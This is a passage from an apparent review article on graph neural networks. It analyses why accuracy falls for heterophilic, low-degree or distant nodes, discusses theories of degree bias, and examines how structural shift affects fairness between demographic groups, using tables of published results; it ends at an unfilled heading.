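| GCN | 51.04 | 34.94 | 32.13 | 43.35 |
| MLP | 68.38 | 33.17 | 24.57 | 34.78 |
| GLNN | 67.51 | 35.89 | 31.51 | 47.01 |
| GCNII | 67.76 | 36.81 | 37.15 | 41.25 |
| GPR-GNN | 57.24 | 34.95 | 42.43 | 35.27 |
| SRGNN | 57.91 | 40.37 | 37.62 | 42.09 |
| EERM | 65.37 | 34.23 | 40.93 | 45.84 |
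| EERM with GCNII | 67.59 | 40.28 | 44.31 | 48.59 |

GCN lost 38 points on Pubmed and on OGBN-Arxiv, 26 on Squirrel and 32 on Chameleon. SRGNN and EERM, two methods for distribution shift, add a penalty during training. SRGNN's penalty is meant to make the learned features robust to shift, and EERM's favours relations that hold across conditions. Both use a GCN unless marked otherwise in the table. They helped on some networks, but the best method on each network was still at least 13 points below the random-split GCN.

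On this split, GCNII beat GCN on three networks, but the ordinary MLP beat it only on Pubmed. Mao and colleagues say that MLP-based and deeper models generally beat GCN here, which fits the results for GCNII but not for the ordinary MLP.

The drop overstates the effect of the mismatch, because the random-split figure averages over mostly majority nodes and the other figures average over minority nodes alone. A better baseline would be the accuracy on those same minority nodes of a GCN trained on the random split, which the table doesn't contain. Minority nodes also seem to be harder to classify even without their links. An MLP, which doesn't use links, reached 54.0 per cent on the standard date-based OGBN-Arxiv split and 33.17 per cent on this one.

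### Is this a distribution shift?

Mao and colleagues use "structural disparity" to mean that a network contains both homophilic and heterophilic nodes. In an appendix, they say this is not a distribution shift between training and test data, because a random split puts both patterns into both sets. Yet in the main text they write that "graph structural shift frequently occurs in most graphs", citing the low accuracy of minority nodes under ordinary splits as evidence.

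Both statements are true, but they apply to different sets of test nodes. In the earlier example, suppose that 80 per cent of nodes are homophilic in both the training set and the test set. Among all nodes at 2.4, the share in class A is then 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.70, in both sets, so there is no shift between them. Among the heterophilic test nodes at 2.4, the share is 0.17. That subgroup has undergone concept shift relative to the training set, even though the split is unbiased.

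A model that uses only aggregated features and learns the training set perfectly will predict A at 2.4. This is the best prediction for the network as a whole, but it is wrong for 83 per cent of the heterophilic nodes there. Labelling more nodes at random wouldn't help, because the new labels would come in the same proportions. The model could do better only with information about which pattern a node follows. The node's own features might provide this, since a node at 0 whose neighbours average 9.6 is probably a heterophilic A node.

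A biased split also makes the training and test sets differ overall. The majority-to-minority split is an extreme case. Mao and colleagues point to another in FaceBook-100, a distribution-shift benchmark whose training and test sets differ by 0.36 in average homophily.

### Hard because heterophilic, or because rare?

In a mostly homophilic network, heterophilic nodes are both rare and linked mainly to nodes of other classes, so either property could explain low accuracy on them. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) separates the two by also examining networks where homophilic nodes are rare. If rarity makes nodes hard to classify, models should have low accuracy on those nodes too.

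They registered their plan in advance and trained six GNNs and an MLP on five networks, with 30 runs for each combination of model and network. They sorted nodes into up to four ranges of local homophily. The rare group was the lowest range in the two homophilic networks and the highest range in the three heterophilic ones. The tail gap is macro-F1 (the average of per-class F1 scores) on the whole test set minus macro-F1 on the rare group, so a positive gap means the model does worse on rare nodes.

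| Network | Rare group | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | Heterophilic, 13.7% of nodes | +0.208 | +0.364 | +0.353 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | Heterophilic, 17.9% | +0.102 | +0.332 | +0.356 |
| Roman-empire | Homophilic, 4.5% | +0.022 | −0.025 | +0.160 |
| Amazon-ratings | Homophilic, 12.0% | −0.044 | −0.408 | −0.196 |
| arxiv-year | Homophilic, 12.9% | +0.028 | +0.070 | 0.000 |

Rare heterophilic nodes were harder for every model, but rare homophilic nodes were not consistently harder. On Amazon-ratings, every model did better on rare homophilic nodes than on the test set as a whole. The MLP had a gap of 0.208 on Pubmed, more than half of GCN's, and this gap cannot come from averaging over neighbours.

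A rare group can also contain more of the difficult classes, so Ness and colleagues reweighted it to match the class mix of the test set. This hardly changed the gaps on the two homophilic networks but reduced them on Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings. On arxiv-year, which is the OGBN-Arxiv network with different labels, GCN was 7.5 points more accurate on the rare homophilic nodes than on the whole test set before reweighting, but 8.8 points less accurate after it.

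They also changed the links of rare nodes without retraining the models. They moved each chosen node's local homophily towards the network's average by one neighbour, and compared the result with a control that altered the same number of links but left local homophily unchanged. Neither change affected any node's degree. On Pubmed and OGBN-Arxiv, the move towards the average made rare nodes more homophilic and improved the scores of GCN and GraphSAGE. On arxiv-year, it made rare nodes less homophilic and the scores fell. If rarity were the main problem, the scores should have risen there too, because the nodes had become more typical.

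Ness and colleagues conclude that their results fit about equally well with the simpler idea that heterophilic nodes are harder whether they are rare or common. This counts against a general law that accuracy falls with distance from the network's average homophily. It is weaker evidence against the two-class theory above, because Amazon-ratings has five classes and an average homophily of 0.376, compared with 0.2 for random links among five equally common classes. Predicting that a node shares its neighbours' class may therefore still work well there. If so, a model trained on that network would be unlikely to learn the reversed rule that makes homophilic nodes hard.

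The Squirrel experiment also suggests the opposite, since accuracy fell when links within a class were added to one side. The two tests used different networks, and Mao and colleagues trained a new model after each change, while Ness and colleagues kept the trained models fixed. Rarity may well matter in networks where neighbours reliably belong to other classes, but such networks seem uncommon among the usual benchmarks.

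### Retraining only the last layer

A model can fail on heterophilic nodes because averaging has destroyed the information it needs, or because its final classifier uses that information badly. To find out which, Ness and colleagues divided each trained GNN into an encoder, which uses the links, and a small classification head that ends in a linear layer. They kept the rest of the model frozen and retrained the last layer alone, then the whole head, and finally trained the entire model again from scratch. All three retrainings used a loss that gives more weight to whichever homophily range the model currently fits worst. On Pubmed, macro-F1 on the heterophilic nodes was:

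| Model | Ordinary training | Last layer | Whole head | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.658 |

ACM-GCN is a model for heterophilic networks that mixes several ways of combining neighbours. For GCN, retraining the last layer recovered about a fifth of the gain from retraining the whole model, and retraining the head recovered nearly nine tenths. Across all networks, 17 combinations of model and network gave statistically significant results. Retraining the last layer recovered more than 70 per cent of the gain in eight of them, and retraining the head did so in 13.

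So the frozen features often contain enough to classify more of these nodes correctly, but the gains usually came with losses on the other nodes. Some of the recovery may only shift accuracy from one group to the other. In the example with a value of 2.4, giving more weight to heterophilic nodes would make the model predict B there, which would raise accuracy on heterophilic nodes and lower it on homophilic ones even though the features don't distinguish between the two. The models also had an advantage over the simple GNNs in the theory, because the GCN and GraphSAGE versions carry each layer's input forward and so keep some trace of a node's own features.

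Sorting training nodes by homophily also requires the true labels of all their neighbours, including test nodes, whose labels are unknown in practice. The retraining therefore helps to diagnose the failure but is not yet a usable remedy.

### How the split affects a reported gap

Test accuracy varies with the proportion of homophilic nodes in the test set, which changes from one random split to the next. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, measured this for nine combinations of model and network, using 200 random test sets for each. Accuracy rose with the test set's average homophily in all nine, including the three on heterophilic networks, which fits the finding that homophilic nodes tend to be easier to classify. Average homophily explained between 2 and 29 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For APPNP on Cora, which had the highest percentage,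 a 0.02 increase in average homophily went with an increase in accuracy of about 1.4 points.

They propose a way of splitting the nodes that removes this variation. It groups nodes into ten ranges of local homophily, sorts them by class within each range, and then assigns them in turn to four equal folds. Each fold serves once as the test set, with one other fold for validation and two for training.

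Jami and colleagues compared this method with random folds and with folds balanced only by class, using seven GNNs on 15 networks. For each GNN and network, they ranked the three methods by how much test accuracy varied between folds, with 1 for the least variation. The average rank was 1.49 for the new method, 2.20 for balancing by class and 2.31 for random folds. The new method ranked best on every network except Wisconsin and Actor, where most nodes fall into the lowest homophily ranges and there is little to balance. On eight of the networks, the choice of method for making the folds changed which GNN was most accurate.

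Balancing the folds makes the training and test sets similar overall, but minority nodes are still a minority in the training set, so the concept shift for that subgroup remains.

Jami and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not gaps between subgroups, but their result also matters for reported gaps. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of homophilic nodes and 50 per cent of heterophilic ones. If the share of homophilic nodes in the test set falls from 80 to 75 per cent, overall accuracy drops from 82 to 80 per cent, but the 40-point gap between the two patterns stays the same. A gap between near and far nodes, however, can depend on how many of each are homophilic. If 90 per cent of the near nodes and 70 per cent of the far ones are homophilic, accuracy is 86 per cent for near nodes and 78 per cent for far ones, even if distance itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

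Averaging over many random splits, as Ma and colleagues did, removes the chance effects of any single split, but not a steady tendency for far nodes to be more heterophilic. To measure the effect of distance alone, researchers would have to compare near and far nodes with the same local homophily.

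## Is the training set the cause, or the node's own place in the network?

Near and far nodes can also differ in degree, and the main rival explanation for the accuracy gap is degree bias, the tendency of GNNs to be more accurate on nodes with many neighbours. If a model misjudges people because they have few links, labelling different people may do little to help them, and they have less reason to object to the organisation's choice of whom to label.

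In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained GCNs on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and a network from Reddit. Among nodes with few neighbours, the error rate dropped steeply as degree increased. In all four networks, most nodes have few neighbours, so the nodes with the highest error rates are also the most common.

### Centrality in the 2021 experiments

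Ma and colleagues also tested whether a node's own place in the network explains the accuracy gaps. They sorted test nodes by four measures of centrality: degree, PageRank (roughly, how often a random walk visits the node), closeness (how short its paths to other nodes are) and betweenness (how many shortest paths run through it). On the small networks, accuracy changed steadily with centrality in only a few combinations of model and network. They concluded that the gaps depend on a node's relation to the training set, which centrality does not measure.

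The two large networks gave mixed results. On OGBN-Arxiv, accuracy did fall as degree or PageRank fell, though less sharply than it did as aggregated-feature distance grew. OGBN-Products again showed no trend. Ma and colleagues suggest that centrality may become related to aggregated-feature distance when the training set is very large, as it is on OGBN-Arxiv, but they left this for later work.

Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Requiring a steady trend across five subgroups is a strict test, and a measure can fail it even if the best-connected fifth does much better than the worst-connected fifth. Han and colleagues also did not find that shortest-path distance beat degree, since neither consistently predicted accuracy. They preferred their own label proximity score, which partly depends on degree.

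### Thirty-eight papers, eleven hypotheses

Many other papers report degree bias, including recent ones such as *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025). They disagree about its cause. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers and found eleven hypotheses. The five most popular were:

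| Hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| The neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information, or too much noise | 21 |
| High-degree nodes have more influence on training | 7 |
| High-degree nodes have more influence on other nodes' predictions as the number of layers grows | 5 |
| Randomly chosen training nodes are more likely to influence predictions for high-degree nodes, which have more links | 3 |
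| The learned features of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around their class centres, or are easier to separate | 3 |

The hypothesis about clustering conflicts with a less popular one, that the learned features of high-degree nodes vary more. Subramonian and colleagues found that researchers had often not tested their hypotheses rigorously, and only three of the 38 papers gave an explicit theoretical link between a node's degree and its error. The hypothesis about randomly chosen training nodes is close to the explanation that Ma and colleagues favour, so the literature on degree bias already includes a version of the training-set explanation.

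### A bound on one node's error

Subramonian and colleagues then derived their own bound. They treat the network and the labels as fixed and the features as random, with each node's features drawn independently from a distribution for its class. This reverses the 2021 theorem's set-up, where the labels were random.

Let s be the model's score for some wrong class minus its score for the true class, so that the model prefers the wrong class when s is positive. If s is negative on average, then

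P(s > 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = (mean of s)² / (variance of s)

R is large when the node lies far from the decision boundary and its score varies little. With a mean of −2, a variance of 1 gives an R of 4 and a limit of 0.2, while a variance of 4 gives an R of 1 and a limit of 0.5. The limit applies only when s is negative on average, so it leaves out nodes that the model tends to get wrong, such as many heterophilic nodes in a homophilic network.

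For a GNN that averages over neighbours, Subramonian and colleagues drop the nonlinear steps and let the model use a separate set of weights for each number of steps from the node. With L layers, they prove that

R ≥ (Σ βₗ)² / (M (L + 1) Σ ωₗ)

where both sums run from l = 0 to L. Here βₗ is the expected contribution to s from the nodes that a random walk reaches after l steps, with l = 0 standing for the node's own features. It is strongly negative when most of those nodes belong to the same class as the node itself. M is an upper limit on the variance of any single node's contribution. The collision probability ωₗ is the chance that two random walks of l steps from the node end in the same place. A low collision probability means that the neighbourhood is diverse, so the average draws on many independent sets of features and varies less.

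### One layer, worked through

In a one-layer GNN, ω₀ is 1 because two walks of no steps always end at the node itself. For a node with d neighbours, two walks of one step choose the same neighbour with probability 1/d, so ω₁ is 1/d. Suppose the node's own features contribute −1 to s on average, each neighbour of its own class also contributes −1 before averaging, and M is ½. If all neighbours belong to the node's class, the βₗ sum to −2, and the square of this sum is 4. Since M(L + 1) is 1, R is at least 4 / (1 + 1/d).

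| Neighbours | R is at least | Limit on the chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.20 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours, which fits the steep early fall in error that Tang and colleagues observed. The limit cannot go below 0.20 here because adding neighbours does not remove the variation in the node's own features.

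These are upper limits, and Subramonian and colleagues note that a matching lower limit would need further assumptions. If s followed a normal distribution and R equalled the values in the table, the chance of misclassification would be about 8 per cent for a node with one neighbour and 3 per cent for a node with ten.

The classes of a node's neighbours can matter more than their number. Suppose that a neighbour of the other class contributes +1, and that a node has ten neighbours, five from each class. The neighbours' contributions then cancel out, the sum of the βₗ is −1, and the limit rises to 0.52, which is worse than the 0.33 for a node with a single neighbour of its own class.

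With more layers, the collision probability also depends on the wider network. In a star, where ten outer nodes each link only to a central one, a two-step walk from the centre always returns to the centre, while one from an outer node is equally likely to end at any of the ten outer nodes. The collision probabilities for zero, one and two steps are 1, 0.1 and 1 for the centre, and 1, 1 and 0.1 for an outer node. Both sets add up to 2.1, although the centre has ten neighbours and an outer node has one. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous link between degree and collision probability, and they regard collision probability as the more fundamental quantity. The two were closely associated in the networks they measured.

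### Two hypotheses that conflict

GCNs average differently, dividing each link's weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A similar bound holds for them, but low-degree nodes do worse for a different reason. Under plain averaging, low-degree and high-degree nodes with similar neighbourhoods have the same average score, but low-degree nodes' scores are more spread out. In a GCN, a node's score grows roughly with the square root of its degree, so low-degree nodes' scores are less spread out but closer to the decision boundary.

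This partly explains why researchers have made opposite claims about variance. High-degree nodes vary more in a GCN, but their average distance from the boundary grows by the same factor, so R hardly changes and the extra variance does not cause their errors.

The type of averaging also affects training. In a GCN, the most that one training step can change a node's loss is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, if other factors are equal, so the limit is four times as high for a node with 16 neighbours as for a node with one. Plain averaging has no such factor. The effect matters mainly when training stops early, because the GNNs that Subramonian and colleagues tested eventually reached their maximum possible training accuracy, often close to 100 per cent.

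### Eight networks

Subramonian and colleagues tested three types of GNN, with plain averaging, GCN-style averaging and learned attention, on eight networks. On the six homophilic networks (two citation, two co-author and two Amazon product networks), high-degree nodes generally had a lower test loss, meaning the model assigned higher probability to their true class. They found no degree bias on the two heterophilic networks, Chameleon and Squirrel. That fits the theory, because having many neighbours helps only if their average points towards the node's own class.

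Because of how the training set was chosen, these results reveal more about the effect of distance from it than the paper brings out. The models were trained on all nodes except 1,000 held back for testing and 500 for validation. In Physics, a network of 34,493 researchers, this left about 96 per cent of nodes in the training set, so even a test node with a single neighbour was very likely to be one link from a training node. Shortest-path distance to the training set was therefore nearly the same for every test node, yet the models still did better on high-degree nodes.

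By contrast, Han and colleagues found that the advantage of being near labelled nodes faded as the share of labels grew. The accuracy gaps by degree and by position may therefore be partly separate effects, with degree still mattering when labels are plentiful. The trend with degree on OGBN-Arxiv, where more than half of the nodes are in the training set, fits this reading as well as it fits Ma and colleagues' explanation. The lack of a trend on OGBN-Products remains unexplained.

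The Physics result does not rule out every role for the training set. High-degree nodes have more labelled neighbours, not just a higher chance of having one, and their aggregated features may be closer to those of training nodes.

### Where the two explanations meet

Tang and colleagues found that a node's chance of having a labelled neighbour rose strongly with its degree. This is expected by chance. If 5 per cent of nodes are labelled at random, a node with one neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of having a labelled neighbour, and a node with ten has a 40 per cent chance. Sorting nodes by degree therefore also roughly sorts them by shortest-path distance to the nearest labelled node.

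Aggregated-feature distance partly measures degree, as in the 2021 test with noisy features. Suppose that features vary around a class average with variance σ², and that each node averages its neighbours' features. For two nodes of the same class with d and e neighbours, none of them shared, the expected squared distance is proportional to σ²(1/d + 1/e). If the training node has four neighbours, 1/d + 1/e is 1.25 for a test node with one neighbour and 0.35 for a test node with ten. In root-mean-square distance, the poorly connected node is almost twice as far from the training node, and redrawing the training set would do little to change this.

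Subramonian and colleagues also relate their theorem to the training set, arguing that βₗ is more negative when a node's neighbours were in it, because the model is more likely to classify those neighbours correctly and by a wide margin. They take this as support for the hypothesis about randomly chosen training nodes. Their formula doesn't quite capture this effect, because a neighbour's expected contribution depends only on its class, whether or not it is labelled. The benefit has to come from training, which fits the weights to the particular features of the labelled nodes.

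The one-layer case shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose that a labelled neighbour contributes −1.5 instead of −1:

| Node | Limit with no labelled neighbour | Limit with one labelled neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Ten neighbours | 0.22 | 0.21 |

A labelled neighbour helps a poorly connected node much more than a node with ten neighbours, because averaging over ten neighbours dilutes its contribution. If this is right, distance from the training set should matter most for low-degree nodes, and a study of distance or degree alone would miss that.

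### Holding one factor fixed

Comparing the accuracy gap by degree with the gap by distance from the training set is a weak test of which factor matters when the two are related. Suppose half of the test nodes have high degree, and 80 per cent of high-degree nodes and 40 per cent of low-degree nodes are near the training set. If only distance matters, and accuracy is 85 per cent for near nodes and 65 per cent for far ones, high-degree nodes still score 8 points higher than low-degree nodes. If only degree matters, and accuracy is 85 per cent for high-degree nodes and 65 per cent for low-degree ones, near nodes still score about 8 points higher than far nodes. Researchers who sorted nodes by only one factor would find a gap whichever factor was responsible.

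A better test would compare nodes of the same degree that are near to and far from the training set. This would show whether an accuracy gap remains, and whether it is wider among low-degree nodes. Researchers could also group nodes by local homophily, because it affects the βₗ more directly than degree does.

Redrawing the training set is a stricter control because each node keeps its degree, features and neighbours while its distance from the training set changes. If a model is less accurate on the same node when the training set is farther away, the node's own place in the network can't be the reason. Ordinary experiments already produce such data. With 1,000 test nodes in each of 40 random splits of Cora, which has about 2,700 nodes, each node is tested about 15 times on average. Researchers would only have to group the results by node instead of averaging them within each split.

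Su and Wu came closest to testing this when they trained on 30 draws of the training set and found higher accuracy for sets closer to the rest of the network. Because the network stayed the same, the result is good evidence that the training set matters in its own right. But they compared average accuracy across draws, not the accuracy of the same nodes under different draws. Training sets close to the rest of the network also probably contain more well-connected nodes, which may be better examples to learn from because their aggregated features are less noisy. Degree could therefore still explain part of the advantage, through the training nodes instead of the test nodes.

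No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have held degree fixed while varying distance. *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* compared degree with another measure as predictors of accuracy but controlled for neither. Ness and colleagues set out to separate rarity from homophily, not degree from distance. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) bases its training method on the most popular hypothesis in the 2024 survey, that low-degree nodes receive too little information.

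## Do structural gaps fall on particular groups of people?

Accuracy can be lower for nodes that are far from the training set, have unusual neighbourhoods or have low degree. None of these properties is defined by gender or race, but a structural gap becomes a demographic one if members of one group have these properties more often. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, for example by counting the women and men in the farthest fifth of test nodes. Most of the evidence is on the related question of whether a model treats groups more unequally where neighbourhoods are unusual.

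### How links and labels combine

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, A and B, everyone has ten neighbours, and 90 per cent of links stay within a group. An organisation has labelled 8 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B. Each neighbour of an A member has a label with probability 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.074, so about 54 per cent of A members have at least one labelled neighbour. For B members the probability is 0.026 per neighbour, so about 23 per cent have at least one.

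The difference requires both conditions. If links ignored the groups, or if the organisation had labelled 5 per cent of each group, the figure would be 40 per cent for both groups. Group size matters more for aggregated-feature distance. If 5 per cent of nodes have labels, a group of 1,000 people has about 50 labelled members and a group of 40 has about two. If the small group's features are unlike everyone else's, only those two labelled people are near its other members.

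Links within groups can also produce unusual neighbourhoods. Suppose that 80 per cent of male students and 20 per cent of female students study engineering, and that 90 per cent of friendships join people of the same gender. About 74 per cent of a male engineer's friends are then engineers, but only 26 per cent of a female engineer's are. A model that predicts the most common subject among a student's friends will predict that every man studies engineering and that no woman does. It is 80 per cent accurate for both genders, but it misses every female engineer, and the statistical parity and equal opportunity differences are both 100 points.

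### Neighbourhoods dominated by one group

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues used artificial networks of 1,000 nodes in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022). They separately controlled two kinds of homophily, the tendency to link within a class and the tendency to link within a sensitive group. They compared GCN, GAT and SGC, which blend a node's features with its neighbours', with four GNNs that keep the two more separate.

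The four separating models had higher F1 scores and smaller differences between groups than the blending models in nearly every kind of neighbourhood. Their advantage was largest where at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per cent of a node's neighbours shared its sensitive attribute. The blending models did especially badly where the two kinds of homophily differed, as they do for the female engineer, with the parity difference worsening by 18 per cent and the equal opportunity difference by 35 per cent.

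A calculation in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why both extremes cause trouble. As with classes A and B in the random network earlier, averaging leaves the two groups equally far apart whether 80 or 20 per cent of each node's neighbours belong to its own group. The groups become indistinguishable on average only when neighbourhoods are evenly mixed. When Li and colleagues altered the links in a network of criminal defendants, most models were fairest near an even mix.

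Hiding the sensitive attribute may not help much. When Loveland and colleagues weakened the attribute's signal in the features to a quarter of its full strength, the blending models' group differences stayed the same or fell by a couple of points. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that averaging over similar neighbours reveals a person's group.

They also tested two real networks. On Pokec, a Slovak social network, with region as the attribute, the parity difference was 6 points for the blending models and 1 point for the separating models, which were also more accurate. The gap between the two families appeared mainly among users who shared a class with fewer than 40 per cent of their neighbours. On NBA, a network of 403 basketball players, the separating models had the larger equal opportunity difference, 11 points against 6, but the network is too small to support a firm conclusion.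 Half of the nodes were in the training set, so a node's distance from that set probably explains little of these results.

### Parity where local homophily is rare

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, connected parity to a mismatch with the training set. Their theory extends the 2023 formula for a simple GNN by giving each node one feature for its class and one for its sensitive attribute. In training, the two always coincide, so every node of class 0 also has attribute 0. The test compares two nodes of class 0 that differ in their attribute. Both have degree d and local homophily h + α, where h is the training level. Their expected scores for the correct class differ by

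G × (1 + d(2(h + α) − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1))

G is larger when the features reveal the attribute more strongly relative to the class. Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference grows as α moves away from zero in either direction. Their formula doesn't support this. With d = 10 and h = 0.8 it gives:

| Test nodes' local homophily | Difference in scores |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.57 G |
| 0.8 (no shift) | G |
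| 0.6 | 0.43 G |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.71 G |
| 0 | −1.29 G |

The groups differ even without any shift, and a moderate shift towards heterophily shrinks the difference. When local homophily is below 0.45, the other group has the advantage. The formula therefore supports the claim that the difference depends on local homophily, but the claim that rare homophily levels make predictions less fair needs experimental evidence.

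For those experiments, Loveland and Koutra built three new benchmarks. They considered the existing fairness datasets too uniform in homophily, too poorly documented, or lacking a genuine sensitive attribute. (Some researchers had used Chameleon and Squirrel, the Wikipedia networks, with a structural property standing in for gender or race.)

| Benchmark | Nodes | Label | Sensitive attribute | Share of links within a class |
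|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 crowdsourcing workers | Banned or not | English or another main language | 0.58 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 students on Facebook | One of five majors | Gender | 0.39 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 Pokec users | One of five jobs | Gender | 0.38 |

They call the last two heterophilic, although random links among five equally common classes would give a share of only 0.2.

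Loveland and Koutra tested seven GNNs, four of them versions of the fairness methods FairGNN and NIFTY, and subtracted an MLP's results from each GNN's. They tested each model on an ordinary random split and on a shifted split, which put nodes with common levels of local homophily mostly in the training set and nodes with rare levels mostly in the test set. The average parity difference was higher on the shifted split than on the random one by 8.6 points on Tolokers-Fair and 13.6 on Pokec-Fair, but 3.4 points lower on FB-Penn94-Fair. The largest single rise was 24 points, for a version of FairGNN on Pokec-Fair.

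They report a near-linear relation between these changes and the mismatch in homophily between training and test nodes. The mismatch was 0.037 on FB-Penn94-Fair, 0.082 on Tolokers-Fair and 0.179 on Pokec-Fair, which ranks the networks in the same order as the changes. But the change in parity grew by 12 points between the first two networks and by only 5 between the second and third, where the mismatch grew about twice as much. Three networks are also too few to establish the shape of any relation.

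Subtracting the MLP's results removes some effects of the features but makes the figures harder to interpret. On Pokec-Fair, NIFTY with a GCN had a parity difference 76 points below the MLP's on the random split and 70 points below it on the shifted one. The gap narrowed by 6 points, which could mean that NIFTY became less fair or that the MLP became fairer.

To separate the kind of homophily from the size of the mismatch, Loveland and Koutra also rewired the networks. Their procedure sets a target distribution of local homophily and works out which nodes must change to reach it. A node with ten neighbours can move from 0.5 to 0.8 by swapping three links to other classes for three links within its own. Adding links alone would take 15 new ones, which would distort its degree. The procedure therefore swaps links first, choosing swaps that also bring the other nodes involved closer to their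 targets, and adds links only when swaps run out.

The shifted split raised the parity difference by 8.8 points on average in the mostly homophilic versions, but lowered it by 5.4 points in the mostly heterophilic ones. This fits the finding of Ness and colleagues that heterophilic nodes tend to be hard to classify whether or not they are rare. The risk to fairness seems to come mainly from being a heterophilic node in a homophilic network, rather than from being unusual in general.

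### Does fairness survive a change of network?

Methods that make a GNN fair on one set of nodes usually lose some, but often not all, of that fairness on a different set. On the three real benchmarks, the parity difference rose by an average of 7.8 points for the fairness methods and 4.1 for the ordinary GNNs. On the rewired networks, it fell by 1.8 points for the fairness methods and rose by 6.4 for the ordinary GNNs.

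The fairness methods lost part of their advantage on the shifted split of Pokec-Fair but kept most of it. They were still 46 to 70 points below the MLP, compared with 22 points for an ordinary GCN. On Tolokers-Fair, NIFTY's small parity difference means little because its F1 score was about 60 points below the MLP's.

Li and colleagues studied a larger change, in which a model trains on one network and then makes predictions on another. They measure fairness by the equalised odds difference, which takes the difference between groups in how often the model is right, separately for each true label, and averages the two. Their theorem is

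Δ(test) − Δ(training) ≤ L × (sum of four distances)

Each combination of label and sensitive attribute, such as women who repay their loans, has its own distance. It is the largest distance from any test node in that group to the closest training node in the same group, measured in the features the model has learned. L limits how fast the model's output changes with those features. The distance is nearly the one Ma and colleagues used, but applied to demographic groups. If the women who repay in the new network are unlike those in the old one, the limit on unfairness loosens.

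The inequality applies at best to average scores. Even if scores vary smoothly, a hard prediction can change when a score moves from 0.51 to 0.49, so a group's accuracy could fall sharply over a short distance.

Li and colleagues' method, FatraGNN, follows from the theorem. It trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the learned features, and trains the GNN to make those predictions fail. A generator makes altered graphs with less balanced neighbourhoods and with features that increase unfairness. An alignment step then makes the representations of nodes with the same label and sensitive attribute more similar across the original and altered graphs.

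They tested it on Bail, a network of defendants with race as the attribute. They trained each model on one community and tested it on four others. The figures below are averages over the four test communities, with accuracy in per cent and differences in points.

| Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 64.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| GCN | 70.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
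| FairVGNN | 68.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| NIFTY | 66.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| EDITS | 69.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| RFR | 69.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| FatraGNN | 72.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

FairVGNN, NIFTY and EDITS are fair GNNs that were not designed for distribution shift, and RFR is a general method for keeping a model fair under shift. All the fairness methods had a smaller equalised odds difference than the GCN, but FairVGNN had a slightly larger parity difference, and on one community it was 11.05 points, against 4.58 for the GCN. FatraGNN was best on average, though its results varied a lot between runs. Its smallest equalised odds difference, 0.43 points, had a standard deviation of 1.14.

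The table ranks methods after the shift but doesn't show how much fairness each one lost. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison, because it reports results for some of the same models on the whole Bail network without a deliberate shift. There, GCN had 84.5 per cent accuracy and a parity difference of 7.4 points, and NIFTY had 77.7 per cent and 5.0 points. The shift therefore seems to have lowered both models' accuracy by more than 10 points while hardly changing parity. For the MLP, accuracy fell from 88.1 to 64.7 per cent and the parity difference rose from 0.8 to 6.9 points. The two teams tuned and selected models differently, so only the large changes are informative.

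A later method, *DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also trains on artificial data that imitate a shift, and it gives priority to small groups when mixing examples to create new ones. *AuCoGNN* extends FatraGNN by automating the generation of networks. Testing under shift is still not routine. Lu and colleagues (2026) split their five networks at random, so their results don't show whether the fairness would hold under shift.

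### Networks with people in them

Most of the evidence that accuracy falls with distance from the training set comes from networks of papers and products, which have no sensitive attributes such as gender or race. The nodes in Coauthor CS, one of the networks Su and Wu used, are people, but the dataset doesn't include a sensitive attribute.

Many fairness datasets have the opposite problem. They describe people and record a sensitive attribute, but their links are artificial. Researchers made German, Credit and Bail from ordinary tables by linking people with similar records. Qian and colleagues found that such links add little. On German, an MLP and a GCN were both about 71 per cent accurate, but the parity difference was 7 points for the MLP and 37 for the GCN. On Bail and Credit, the MLP was more accurate and had a smaller parity difference. In such a network, a person far from the training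 set is just someone with an unusual record, so the data can't be used to study how social ties affect fairness. Three of the five networks that Lu and colleagues used were built this way.

The links did help on Pokec, where they are real friendships. On one part of it, the GCN was 69.4 per cent accurate and the MLP 65.2. This leaves researchers with a handful of networks that combine people, real ties and a sensitive attribute. The published results on those networks compare parity between groups, not accuracy at different distances from the training set.

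### Who is said to be harmed

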